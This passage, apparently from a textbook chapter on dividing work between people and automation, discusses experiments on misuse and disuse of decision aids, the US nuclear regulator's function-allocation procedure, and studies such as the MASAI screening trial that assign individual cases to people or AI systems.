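In one experiment on spotting a soldier, people saw the aid's answer before giving their own. On a measure derived from signal detection theory, their error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as more misuse (relying on the aid too much) than disuse (relying on it too little). But even a sensible person would make more errors when the aid was wrong. If you could not see the soldier and the aid was right 90 per cent of the time, your best choice would be to follow it,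 even though you would be wrong whenever it was. The figures are therefore clearer evidence that the aid influenced people than that people relied on it too much.

In other experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether to be scored on their own answers or the aid's in ten randomly chosen trials, earning a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Even among people who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own answers, a clear case of disuse because it cost them money.

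The order of the answers may explain why the experiments' results differed, but the experiments also measured reliance differently. In the first, people could combine their own judgement with the aid's on every photograph, while in the others they chose once between the two. A plant manager therefore has reason to be cautious about concluding that hiding the computer's answer until the operator has decided would cause disuse.

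People gave several reasons for relying on themselves. In one experiment, almost a quarter said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others thought they should earn a reward through their own work, which is a concern about fairness rather than accuracy. People also expected too much of the aid beforehand, predicting that it would make about 14 errors in 200 photographs, compared with 46 for a human helper. An aid that is better than its user can still disappoint if the user expects it to be nearly perfect.

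Dzindolet and colleagues propose that operators compare the aid's apparent reliability with their own, and that biases distort both estimates. Making the aid more reliable therefore doesn't change how operators use it until they believe it is better than they are. Regularly telling people how well they and the aid were doing reduced disuse. For the pumps, a record of whether the operator or the computer was right about each suspected bearing might do more than better sensors to help operators use the computer sensibly.

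Their framework also predicts that people will rely on automation more when they are tired, busy or bored, and less when failure carries a heavy penalty. They mention soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned off automated systems during the Gulf War. This agrees with the prediction, but a few interviews do not show whether the soldiers were wrong to do so.

### A nuclear regulator's procedure

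Some industries require designers to justify how they allocate functions between people and machines. A method written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 placed each function on a chart, with one axis for how well a person would perform it and the other for how well a machine would. Unlike Fitts's list, the chart could show that both would do badly, in which case the designer should change the function. If both would do well, the designer could choose on other grounds, such as cost or the quality of the operator's job.

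The commission's later guidance for reviewing control-room designs, *NUREG-0711*, makes function allocation one of twelve parts of a review. Under its third revision, from 2012, the designer should start with the functions that keep the plant safe, such as removing heat from the reactor. For each function, the designer has to establish what shows that it is needed, available, working and achieving its purpose, and when it can stop.

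The designer then allocates each function to people, to automation or to a combination, and gives the technical reasons. The allocation has to include the operators' duty to monitor automatic functions, detect their failures and take over when necessary. Finally, the designer describes the operators' role across all the functions and shows that it makes sense as a whole. The designer should revisit the analysis when the plant changes.

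In 2010, Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared guidance for the commission that uses five levels of automation instead of ten: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception, and autonomous operation. Under operation by consent, the automation waits for the operator's approval, and under operation by exception, it proceeds unless the operator objects. These two levels correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the older scale.

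If the pumps belonged to a nuclear plant, a designer who made the bearing check automatic would also have to document who would notice a dead sensor, what that person would see, and whether they would have time to respond alongside their other work. The procedure does not calculate the best allocation, so two competent designers could follow it and reach different answers. Its advantage is that reviewers can see each designer's reasons and challenge them before anyone builds the control room.

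### Dividing the cases instead of the functions

These methods mostly assign a function permanently to a person or a machine. Inagaki objects that designers also have to decide *when* each should perform it, as they do in traded control. Recent studies of decision aids go further and assign individual cases to a person or a machine.

One reason is that combining people and machines often gives worse results than using the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found this on average in their 2024 analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. The combination tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the machine, but when the machine was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. This loss can happen when an operator checking a very good machine wrongly overrules it, as in the pump example.

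Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best way to divide cases between people and an AI system in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, with or without the system's prediction. They gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the system was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the system was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the system's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from the automation, and showing people the predictions added almost nothing.

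For the pumps, this would mean letting the computer clear those with normal readings, stop those that are obviously failing, and send the operator to the rest. The policy depends on the computer's confidence being justified. A loose sensor might give steady, normal readings even if the pump were failing, and nobody would check it. To guard against this, the operator could also inspect a few randomly chosen pumps that the computer had cleared.

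A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, MASAI, tested a similar division on more than 100,000 women. Normally, two radiologists examine every mammogram. For half the women, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer and sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method required 44 per cent fewer readings and detected 29 per cent more cancers. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial does not establish how much of the improvement came from dividing the cases.

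Some of the extra cancers found at screening could be harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the AI system and 1.76 without it, which was enough to conclude that the new arrangement was no worse, but not that it was better. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial supports using the AI system to decide which images need a second person to look at them, but it did not test whether any images could safely go without human review.
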